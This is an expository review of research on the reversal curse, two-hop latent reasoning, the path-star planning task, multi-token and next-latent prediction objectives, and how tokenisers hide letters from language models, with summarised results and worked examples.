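Jeon and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer networks that learned pairs of letters in a single order. The diffusion model answered 34% to 56% of reversed questions correctly, depending on sequence length, while a left-to-right model answered none correctly. Accuracy also depended on how the network encoded position, as the theory predicts. For sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% when position was mixed into the stored content, 43.1% with the rotary encoding that most current models use, and 99.8% with an encoding that only adds a distance term to the attention scores. The proofs apply only to one-layer networks. In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, fine-tuning in one direction also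 raised the probability of the correct reversed answer, but it remained below that of the forward answer.

### Is the failure inherent in left-to-right training?

Several groups have concluded that the next-token objective causes the reversal curse, but the loss function itself has no preferred direction. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues that, under some technical conditions, training on text and training on the same text written backwards are equivalent problems. A model trained on backward text should then have the opposite gap. The order in which a fact appears in the data determines which question the model can answer, and training on both orders removes the gap without changing the objective.

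A harder test is whether a left-to-right model can learn the reverse of a fact it has only seen forwards. Ma and colleagues showed that it sometimes can when its training data includes an "identity bridge", extra sentences that link each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These sentences add no information about who is married to whom, but they change the weights the network learns.

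A simplified case with one couple shows how. Each number in this table measures how strongly a name in the question supports a name as the answer, and x is the value for the reversed fact, which no training sentence sets directly.

| | Question mentions Alice | Question mentions Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | 1 (Alice is Alice) | x |
| Answer "Bob" | 1 (Alice's husband is Bob) | 1 (Bob is Bob) |

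In networks of this kind, gradient descent favors weights with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and tends to be lower when the rows follow a common pattern. Without the identity sentences, the two diagonal entries are 0 and the norm is 1 + |x|, so x stays at 0 and the model can't answer the reversed question. With the identity sentences, the norm is about 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so the lowest-norm weights include the reversed fact. The word "wife" or "husband" in the question then determines which of the two names the model gives.

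Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer. They assume that the network represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so the proof takes the meaning of the inverse relation as given.

With Llama-3.2-1B and 100 invented couples, the recipe raised accuracy on reversed questions from zero to about 50%, but it was fragile. The plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all, so the researchers had to use "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers but 10% for three-token names. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob.

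So the failure is not an absolute limit of left-to-right models, because this one never saw a sentence that gave Alice as Bob's wife. But "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" is close to such a sentence, since it trains the model to name the wife of a man it should recognize as Bob. It also has to be written separately for every couple. I would call the reversal curse the normal result of left-to-right training on one-directional data. Choosing the data carefully can partly prevent it.

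### The same fact in the prompt

The failure concerns knowledge in the weights. Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when "A is B" is in its prompt. Coda-Forno and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by Andrew Lampinen and others, describe a general pattern in which models use information in context flexibly but often can't do the same with what they learned in training. Reversal probably works in context because attention can connect the question to the word B in the prompt and then to the name beside it, so the network doesn't need a stored link from B to A.

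Models have to learn even how to reverse a relation stated in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gave GPT-2 a sentence about a father and son, then a reversed version to complete. GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability to a wrong name than to the right one, even after training on a large amount of web text.

If a model could first write down the forward fact, it could then reverse it in context. But to recall "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", the model has to start with the name it is being asked for, so it has to propose names and check them. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trains models to think before they answer reversed questions about invented celebrities. The models also practice producing the names without a question, so that they have some chance of coming up with them.

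### Two facts learned separately

A chain of thought is more obviously useful when a question requires two facts, each in the direction the model learned. Suppose a model knows that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" directly, the model has to find Hay, the bridge between the two facts, without writing the name, and then look up Hay's birthplace.

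Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (first titled *The Two-Hop Curse*) by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on facts about 693 invented trios of person, spouse and city. For 450 of the trios, the training data also included the two-step questions with their answers, both with and without a chain of thought, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts.

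All four models learned the single facts and could usually join them with a chain of thought. Without one, they did no better than chance on the 243 new trios. In the two open models, the loss on the correct city was about the same as on a random one. The other conditions, which they tested on Llama 3 8B, gave different results:

| How the model got the two facts | Two-step questions without a chain of thought |
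|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| First invented, second known from pretraining | About 20% correct |

In the last condition, a typical invented fact was that a fictional person's favorite programming language is Scala, and the question might ask who created that language. The model knew only about 65% of the second facts, so it joined roughly three in ten of the pairs it could have joined. When both facts come from the same document, the model may succeed without joining them, because it can learn a direct link from Russ to Showing.

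A transformer passes through its layers once, so it must look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If this were the only obstacle and facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, so accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order by training the first facts into the early layers and the second facts into later ones, but accuracy stayed at chance.

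### A name to say and a name to read

Balesni and colleagues suspected that models have trouble with two-step questions because the bridge entity plays a different role in each fact. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the network to predict "Hay", while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it what to predict after reading "Hay". The loss doesn't push the network to form similar internal states in the two cases, just as it doesn't link the two directions of a fact.

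Shi (2026) tested this idea in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* by fine-tuning models on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models could state the new facts almost perfectly. But when asked for the head of state of the person's country, they were right only 30% of the time, compared with 51% to 54% for the same kind of question about their original knowledge. The network often still represented the old country. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, its state at the end of the phrase describing the country was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions.

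When Shi replaced that state with the one the model has when it reads the new country's name, accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B rose from between 21% and 28%, depending on the training method, to about 54%. The model could therefore do the second step once it had the right input. Shi then added a term to the training loss:

extra loss = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the network's state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's state at the word "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". Adding this term and another that keeps similar facts unchanged raised accuracy to between 62% and 71% in three models. On the mixed benchmark of invented and real facts from Balesni and colleagues, accuracy rose from 17% to 49% in Llama 3 8B, which could correctly state 67% of the second facts.

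The choice of target makes this strong evidence. When Shi used the vector that makes the model output "Japan" as the target, accuracy was only 22% to 23%. Balesni and colleagues had also tried similar targets in one of their experiments, without improvement.

In all of Shi's tests, however, the model had learned the second fact in pretraining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that a new second fact may cause a separate problem. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on symbolic facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of them, the "practiced facts", also appeared in two-step questions.

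| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | Perfect, after long training |
| Not practiced | Practiced | Improves late in training |
| Practiced | Not practiced | Near chance |
| Not practiced | Not practiced | Near chance |

Success on a two-step question depends on whether the network was trained to use the second fact as a second step. When a question required only one fact, the lower layers had found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only converted it into an output. In a two-step question, the upper layers had to look up the second fact, and they had learned to do this only for facts that were used as a second step in training.

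Zhang and colleagues solved this by giving the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, in effect running the same layers twice. The network can then look up the same facts in both passes, and the model succeeded on all four kinds of question. In another synthetic setting, *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) got a model to answer two-step questions by adding examples that map each bridge to itself. Ma and colleagues later adapted this original identity bridge for reversal.

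### Newer models and the chain of thought

Results on questions about real facts are harder to interpret, because the two ends of the chain may have appeared together in the training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions where this was likely. The best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the bridge between them was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

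Large models have since improved considerably at multi-step questions. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions that combine real facts in unlikely ways, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning first.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
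|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four steps. The Gemini figures are slightly uncertain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some answers may have used hidden reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports a further large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The two-hop curse is therefore not a general limit on current models. The results with invented facts still matter for anyone who adds new knowledge to a model by fine-tuning, because models most often fail to combine facts when they learned them that way.

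Models have also become better at joining facts given in the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) that models tended to guess at random when the prompt also contained distracting statements. Greenblatt later gave Claude Opus 4.5 complete lookup tables for each step, and it answered two-step and three-step questions perfectly when the prompt repeated the tables and the question.

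Meaningless extra text can help too. Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-step questions, and 60% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were added after the question. The extra tokens let the network do more computation, but they can't carry an intermediate answer back to its first layer, as a chain of thought does. Once the model has written "Hay", it reads the name like any other word, and the second step becomes an ordinary one-step question.

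Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5 was right half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. That length has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Since GPT-4, the corresponding length for models that can write out their reasoning has grown about twice as fast.

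## A path-finding puzzle that next-token training fails to teach

A two-step question is hard to answer immediately because the model has to find the link between the two facts without writing it down. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a puzzle that can require many unwritten steps before the first real choice. A short program can solve it, but networks trained in the ordinary way did no better than guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed next-token training itself.

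### One choice at the center of a star

In this path-star task, several arms of equal length lead away from a central point, or node. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the center and the far end of one arm. The model has to write the path between them. Here is a small example with two arms:

- 17 → 42 → 8 → 63
- 17 → 5 → 91 → 30

The prompt might list the connections as "91 30, 17 42, 8 63, 5 91, 42 8, 17 5" and then give 17 as the start and 63 as the goal. The correct answer is "17, 42, 8, 63".

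The only real choice is between 42 and 5. The easiest way to choose is to work backwards from the goal. Only one connection ends at 63, and it starts at 8. Only one ends at 8, and it starts at 42, which is next to the center. But the model has to write the path forwards, so it must trace the whole arm internally before it writes 42.

The numbers change from puzzle to puzzle, so the model can't memorize a map. The training and test puzzles have the same number of arms and the same arm length, so failures on the test puzzles happen in distribution. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) also uses star graphs to study planning without written steps, because the connections near the center give no clue to the right choice.

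### How the correct answer gets in the way

Under teacher forcing, the model always sees the correct earlier tokens during training, even where it would have chosen others. In the example, it therefore learns from three separate problems:

| Path so far | Next node | What the model needs to find |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 42 | The arm that leads to 63 |
| 17, 42 | 8 | The connection that starts at 42 |
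| 17, 42, 8 | 63 | The connection that starts at 8 |

The last two are simple lookups that ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once a network has learned the shortcut, the later nodes add almost nothing to the loss, so only the first choice can still train it to trace the arm back from the goal.

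The next-token test would hardly reveal the problem. Suppose there are two arms with 19 nodes each, and a model guesses the arm and looks up the rest. If it is shown the correct earlier nodes at each step, it gets about 97% of the steps right, but when it writes the path itself, the path is correct only half the time.

Learning the first choice on its own is hard because getting only some of the steps right usually doesn't reduce the loss. Suppose the choice takes four lookups in a row, and the network could use any of ten rules for each one, such as "find this number in the list and return the number just before it". That gives 10,000 combinations. If even one rule is wrong, the chain usually ends at an irrelevant node, so the loss is no better than if all four were wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to find the right combination grows exponentially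 with the number of lookups. But they also note that all the lookups in this puzzle follow the same rule, so a network biased towards repeating one rule would have only ten candidates to try.

### Two changes that work

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 puzzles of each shape until they fitted the training data. These are the shares of new puzzles that GPT-2 Large, an already pretrained model, solved completely:

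| Arms | Nodes in the path | Ordinary training | No correct earlier nodes | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary training, the model picked the correct arm about as often as random guessing would. A small transformer trained from scratch and a Mamba model gave similar results, so neither pretraining nor the transformer architecture explains the failure.

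Two further experiments support the proposed cause. When the researchers gave the networks a random first node, the networks followed that arm to its end almost every time, except on the 20-arm puzzle, which was hard to fit even in training. When the researchers trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, it still did no better than chance. The first node is therefore hard to learn by itself, and the shortcut removes the help that the rest of the path could have given.

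The first successful change, teacherless training, replaces the correct earlier nodes with dummy tokens, so the model has to predict the whole path from the prompt. The node just before the goal is then the easiest to find, and GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes first. But the method failed on the longest and widest puzzles, the small transformer solved only the easiest one, and Mamba solved none. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method did not work consistently.

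Writing the path backwards worked much better, because each step is then a lookup with one answer. The small networks also succeeded this way, except when the puzzle had 20 arms. As with reversed facts, what the model learns depends largely on the order in which the data present the same information. A chain of thought could have the same effect if the model first wrote the path backwards and then reversed it.

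Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose a similar problem. A writer may decide on a secret before inventing the conflict that the secret will later explain. Under teacher forcing, the model can predict the explanation from the conflict and clues already in the text, so it may never learn to plan all three together. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

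### A different problem from accumulating errors

An older criticism of language models, from LeCun and others, is that small errors accumulate as a model writes. This argument assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well and goes wrong only when it continues from its own output. If so, checking the output and going back after a mistake might be enough to fix the problem.

In the path-star task, the model fails at choosing the first node. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the small transformer the correct first node, it completed the path almost perfectly, even when the path had 40 nodes.

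They conclude that no checking procedure could make such a model solve the task, but this is too strong for their puzzle. A program could make the model start down each arm in turn and keep the path that reaches the goal, which takes at most ten attempts with ten arms. Trying every path would be impractical if the path branched at every node, since 19 choices between two branches give more than 500,000 paths.

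### When the graph is in the weights

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) later found an important exception, which they report in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They used one huge star instead of a new small one for each puzzle, and did not list its connections in the prompt. The network had to memorize them from separate training examples, each giving a node and one of its neighbors. It was also trained to write the path from the center to the end of an arm, but only for 75% of the arms. For the other arms, the training data included every connection but never the whole path.

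Networks trained on next-token prediction could now find the unseen paths, with up to 100% accuracy. The largest stars had 10,000 arms and at least 50,000 nodes, so a random guess would almost never be right. But when the graph was in the prompt, the same type of network failed on stars with only two arms.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues also trained networks on the memorized connections and only the first node of each path, and the networks still succeeded. The original argument therefore fails where it claims that the first choice is hard to learn on its own. The result also counts against another possible explanation, that the Clever Hans cheat is harder to learn when the connections are in the weights, so training on the later nodes still teaches the network to work backwards. In that case, the network trained on full paths should have learned the later nodes first, but it did not.

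The researchers explain this with a distinction between two kinds of memory. In associative memory, each node has an arbitrary vector, and a separate table of weights, W, records which nodes are neighbors. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves are arranged to reflect the graph. In their simplest forms, the support that node u gives to node v as the next token is

associative: Φ(u)ᵀ · W · Φ(v)

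geometric: Φ(u) · Φ(v)

where Φ(u) is the vector for node u. With associative memory, finding the first node means looking up one neighbor after another. With geometric memory, one comparison can be enough. Suppose the network has memorized the small example and gives 63 the vector (0.9, 0.1), 42 the vector (0.8, 0.2) and 5 the vector (0.1, 0.9). The product of 63 and 42 is 0.74, while that of 63 and 5 is only 0.18. The network can therefore choose 42 without tracing the arm, however long the arm is.

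In the large stars, the vectors for the first and last nodes of an arm were closer to each other than to those of other arms, even when the network had been trained only on the individual connections and never on finding a path. When the researchers fixed the vectors in advance, so that no such arrangement could form, the networks failed.

It is still unclear why the network builds something like a map from local facts. In one tiny example, a lookup table could fit the data after two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100, so speed of learning doesn't explain why the network ends up with that arrangement. In a simpler two-layer network, the researchers traced a similar tendency to the way training favors the broad structure of a graph, but they have not explained it for transformers.

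The result shows that teacher forcing doesn't always make such a choice unlearnable. The shortcut is harmful only if the remaining choice is hard, which depends on how the network stores the graph. When the graph is fixed, the network can arrange the nodes gradually throughout training. In the original task, 42 may be on the same arm as 63 in one puzzle and on a different arm in the next, so no fixed arrangement of the numbers can help.

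This pattern is the opposite of the one with reversed facts, where models could use a fact in the prompt but often not one in the weights. The two problems still overlap, because on large stars the network had to learn each connection in both directions to avoid the reversal curse. All these experiments used symbols and transformers of modest size, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is uncertain whether natural language would give the same result.

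### A difficult task, not an impossible one

Next-token training can succeed even when the graph is in the prompt. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the list of connections as well as the answer, and gave them a constant supply of new puzzles. Left-to-right models then learned the task. They needed far more examples when trained to predict only the answer, as Bachmann and Nagarajan's models were.

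The number of puzzles needed for training still rose steeply with the size of the graph for left-to-right models, but much more slowly for diffusion models, which can fill in the nodes in any order and learned to start at the goal. This advantage disappeared when both kinds of model had to write the path backwards or predict only the first node, which is good evidence that the order of writing causes the difference. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) also reports near-perfect accuracy for several diffusion models on puzzles where a left-to-right model guessed, although in some training runs the diffusion models never learned to work backwards from the goal.

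The part of the original claim that still holds is mostly about efficiency. Next-token training can teach a model to look ahead, but it may need an impractical amount of data when the graph is new each time.

### Predicting several tokens at once

A less drastic change than removing the correct earlier tokens is to make the model predict further ahead. Multi-token prediction gives the network several outputs, each for a different distance into the future. The loss at one position is

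loss = −(1/k) · [log p₁(next token) + log p₂(token after that) + ... + log pₖ(k-th token ahead)]

With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. Here, the extra outputs are used only during training, and the trained model still generates one token at a time.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that training a model to predict one extra token was enough for it to solve two-armed stars with five-node paths. With 500,000 training puzzles, the model reached 100% accuracy, while a next-token model stayed at 50%.

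They explain this with a smaller star, whose arms are 17 → 42 → 8 and 17 → 5 → 91. If the goal is 8, the second output has to be 8, which the model can copy from the prompt. Learning to copy it teaches the first layer to attend to the goal when the model has to choose between 42 and 5. The second layer then only has to find the connection that ends at 8. Under next-token prediction, attending to the goal doesn't clearly help until the second layer has also learned its part, so neither layer gets a clear training signal. Huang and colleagues proved this for a simplified two-layer transformer and saw the same attention pattern in a standard eight-layer one.

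Predicting several tokens at once helps even when the Clever Hans cheat isn't available. A tree that branches at every node rules out the cheat, because the previous node doesn't reveal the next one. Next-token models began to learn this task as data and model size increased, but multi-token models usually did better. Predicting seven tokens instead of one also raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% on 3-SAT, a logic problem in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

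### Merging states that should stay apart

Multi-token prediction might also help with the kind of world-model gap seen in Othello, where a network merges boards that differ only in their later consequences. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, argue that multi-token prediction makes a model's internal states more similar for histories that lead to the same future. This is useful when two routes reach the same corner, but it can also cause the model to learn connections that don't exist.

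They demonstrate this with two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. A model that predicts two steps ahead learns that both C and D lead to E. When it then learns that E comes two steps after A, it can reduce its loss by strengthening the link from A to C or the one from A to D. In their small linear model, both links grew stronger, although A never leads to D in the data.

The researchers also measured the similarity of the network's internal states in path-finding tasks. On random graphs, training on four tokens instead of one raised the similarity between histories with the same goal and the same next position from 0.29 to 0.44. The similarity between histories with the same goal but different next positions rose more, from 0.11 to 0.30, so the two cases became harder to tell apart. On graphs that resemble street networks, the similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.32 for the same next position and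 only from 0.09 to 0.12 for different ones, which is much closer to what a good map requires.

To fix this, they train the predicted future states to match both the states the network later reaches and the vectors for the correct tokens. They report fewer illegal shortcuts and better recovery from disturbances, including on the Manhattan taxi data. On their random graphs, however, this did not make the two cases easier to tell apart.

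### Predicting the next internal state

Next-latent prediction applies a similar idea one step at a time. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh and colleagues add a small helper network that receives the transformer's current internal state and the next token, and predicts the next internal state. The training loss becomes

loss = next-token loss + λ₁ · state error + λ₂ · prediction error

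The state error is the distance between the predicted and actual states. The prediction error measures how much the token probabilities computed from the two states differ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. The transformer can generate text without the helper.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if the network learns both tasks exactly, its current state contains everything in the earlier text that is relevant to predicting the rest. The state gives the probabilities of the next token. For each possible token, the helper gives the next state, which gives the probabilities of the token after that, and so on to the end of the text.

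But the theorem doesn't guarantee that two routes to the same corner produce the same state, because a state that also recorded the taxi's route would meet the condition. Any pressure to merge these states must come from something else, perhaps the need to keep the updates simple enough for a small helper network.

Teoh and colleagues tested three shapes of the path-star task, the largest with seven arms and seven-node paths, and next-latent prediction solved nearly 100% of puzzles for each. Multi-token prediction did not succeed on all three, even though it predicted far enough ahead to include the goal. Difficulty may explain the apparent conflict with Huang and colleagues, whose two-armed stars were smaller and whose training set was up to two and a half times as large.

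On the Manhattan random walks, all the objectives produced legal next turns 100% of the time, but other measurements separated them:

| Measurement | Next-token | Multi-token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes when 75% of turns are random detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Compression score | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Effective number of dimensions in the internal states | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |

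Multi-token prediction greatly reduced the number of dimensions without improving the compression score. A model can therefore use fewer dimensions without getting better at merging the right states, which fits Zhong and colleagues' warning.

Beckmann and colleagues compared the insides of two small networks trained on the same walks with different objectives:

| Measurement | Next-token | Next-latent |
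|---|---|---|
| Next intersection predicted after a legal turn | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Exact set of legal turns recovered | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| Intersections where editing the position usually worked | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Long rides without an illegal turn | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Success on the hardest detour test | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Compression score | 0.523 | 0.556 |

The first row is the clearest sign that next-latent prediction teaches the network more of the map. This is unsurprising, because the probe tests nearly the same thing the objective trains, which is predicting the state that follows the current one after a given turn. The network improved much less on the two driving tests, by about one percentage point or less, so the choice of training routes still matters far more.

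The benefit for ordinary text is also modest so far. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Average scores on eight language benchmarks were 58.8% with next-token prediction, 58.7% with multi-token prediction and 59.2% with the better version of next-latent prediction. That version was slightly worse at predicting the next token, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 10.88, compared with 10.52 for the next-token model. As with the planetary orbits, a developer who compared the two only by next-token loss would have chosen the next-token model.

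## Letters, digits and symbols: what the tokeniser conceals

In the path-star task, the prompt contained every connection the network needed, but the network had difficulty using them. Questions about letters and digits add another difficulty, because the tokeniser hides the characters inside each token and the model has to infer them from indirect evidence. Many people first heard of this problem in 2024, when popular chatbots kept answering that "strawberry" contains two r's.

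### Building a vocabulary by merging

Byte-pair encoding builds its vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text (an unaccented English letter takes one byte). It then finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, makes that pair a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

Suppose the sample contains "berry" four times, "merry" three times, "her" three times and "dry" twice. The first four merges are:

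| Merge | Most frequent pair | Times it occurs | "berry" after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + r | 10 | b, er, r, y |
| 2 | r + y | 9 | b, er, ry |
| 3 | er + ry | 7 | b, erry |
| 4 | b + erry | 4 | berry |

The tokeniser then applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text. With only these four merges, "merry" becomes "m, erry" and "strawberry" becomes "s, t, r, a, w, berry". The tokens "er", "ry", "erry" and "berry" all contain an r, but the network receives them as four unrelated numbers.

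GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025). *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) shows that GPT-4's tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the network receives the token IDs 496, 675 and 15717. To count the r's, the model must have learned that token 496 contains one, token 675 none and token 15717 two.

Tokenisers differ in how they split the same word. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* that "antidisestablishmentarianism" becomes four to nine tokens, depending on the tokeniser. The split can also depend on the surrounding text. According to the online guide *Tokenization*, GPT-4's tokeniser splits "unbelievable" into "un", "belie" and "vable" when the word stands alone, but makes it a single token when a space comes before it.

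### Learning to spell without receiving letters

In ordinary text, writers seldom say how a word is spelled, because readers can see it. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) compares spellings to commonsense facts, which writers also leave out because everyone knows them. Yet models learn a good deal about spelling, and *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) examines where that knowledge comes from.

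In one study, researchers trained a small GPT on web text, then trained a probe to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter. Guessing would be right half the time. The probe was right 66.7% of the time on the small GPT's embeddings and 84.0% of the time on those of GPT-J, a larger public model.

Language models learn about spelling partly from its link to meaning. "Dream" and "dreaming" have related meanings and share letters, so a model that has learned something about one can apply it to the other. When Sato and Sasano replaced every item in the vocabulary with its own random string, which kept the grammar but broke this link, the probe's accuracy fell to 53.8%.

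The other source is the tokeniser. In the example above, e + r is the first merge, so no word can have a token ending in e followed by one starting with r. A network that learns which tokens never follow each other has therefore learned something about their letters. Sato and Sasano tested this on text in which they had replaced every letter at random. The probe still reached 58.2% with byte-pair encoding, but only 50.0% when each whole word was a token.

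Models learn slowly from this indirect evidence. Cosma and colleagues trained small networks on invented words and tasks such as removing a letter or reversing a sentence. The networks failed at the letter tasks for a long time and then improved suddenly. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a network with 45 million parameters began to succeed after 180,000 training steps. With 16,384 tokens, it needed 260,000. The ratio of these step counts is close to the square root of two, which fits their theory that the delay grows with the square root of the vocabulary size. When they added a small module that let each token attend to its own letters, the same network needed 53,000 steps with either vocabulary.

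Larger models can spell most words on request. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four models a few examples and asked them to spell single tokens of at least five letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of them entirely correctly, and Amber-6.7B, the weakest of the four, spelled 58.9% correctly.

To find out where the letters come from, Hiraoka and Inui first trained probes on the token embeddings. In the three models with large vocabularies, the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time but became progressively less accurate on later ones. They then probed each layer at the point where the model was about to write the next letter. Accuracy dipped in the middle layers and rose sharply at what they call a breakthrough layer, a little before halfway through LLaMA3-8B and later in some of the others. In three of the four models, attention to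 the token being spelled also peaked at this layer.

A probe in the last layers may only detect what the model is about to write, so high accuracy there is unsurprising. The position of the breakthrough is more informative because it suggests that the model retrieves most letters when it needs them, by looking back at the token, rather than having the full spelling available from the start. To say how many r's a word contains, the model needs all the letters at once, which is a different task from writing them one by one.

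### Does the tokeniser explain the miscounts?

The usual explanation for the strawberry error is that the model never received the letters. Barolo (2026) explains it this way in *From Tokens to Agents*, and *StringLLM* (2024) also blames tokenisation for failures on strings. Other papers disagree, including *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), which studies simple counting questions about words.

Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested the explanation in *CharBench*, a benchmark first released in 2025, with 175,000 strings of four to ten characters. They told seven models to answer with only a number, which ruled out a chain of thought.

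| Question | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this letter occur? | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| How many different letters are there? | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Where does this letter first occur? | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Where does this letter last occur? | 32.4% | 63.1% |

Uzan and Pinter then correlated correct answers with features of the word. When counting a letter, models made more mistakes if the letter occurred more often (an average correlation of −0.31 with correct answers) or the word was longer (−0.21). The number of tokens hardly seemed to matter (−0.05).

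For questions about position, the length of the token containing the letter mattered more. In GPT-4o, the correlation between token length and correct answers was about −0.25 for both questions, stronger than for any other feature. That makes sense if the model has to work out a letter's position within a token without access to the token's individual letters. In several of the weaker models, other features mattered more.

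The near-zero correlation for the number of tokens doesn't rule out an effect of the tokeniser, though. Letters are harder to count in longer words, which usually have more tokens. If cutting a word into smaller pieces makes its letters easier to count, the two effects could cancel out. Testing this would require comparing words of the same length.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) pairs English words with random strings of the same length. Tokenisers cut the random strings into shorter pieces, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English, so more of their characters are visible to the model. Of 197 comparisons across models and tasks, 25 showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. This is decent evidence that tokenisation does some harm, although most comparisons showed no clear difference.

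Their other main piece of evidence is weaker. When models had to give the number of letters in an English word without reasoning first, accuracy fell from 97.7% (43 of 44) for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. But words with more tokens also tend to be longer. And if hidden letters were the whole problem, one-token words should be the hardest, since all their letters are hidden. Models got nearly all of these right, probably because they are common words whose length the models have learned.

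There is also reason to doubt that the 77.3% score on CharBench measures counting. Few letters occur more than once in a short word, so a model that always answered "one" would often be right. It would also make more mistakes as the true count rose, which is the pattern Uzan and Pinter found. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using equal numbers of words with one, two and three occurrences of the letter. The models tested had 2 to 9 billion parameters and had to answer immediately. They scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models answered "one" most of the time.

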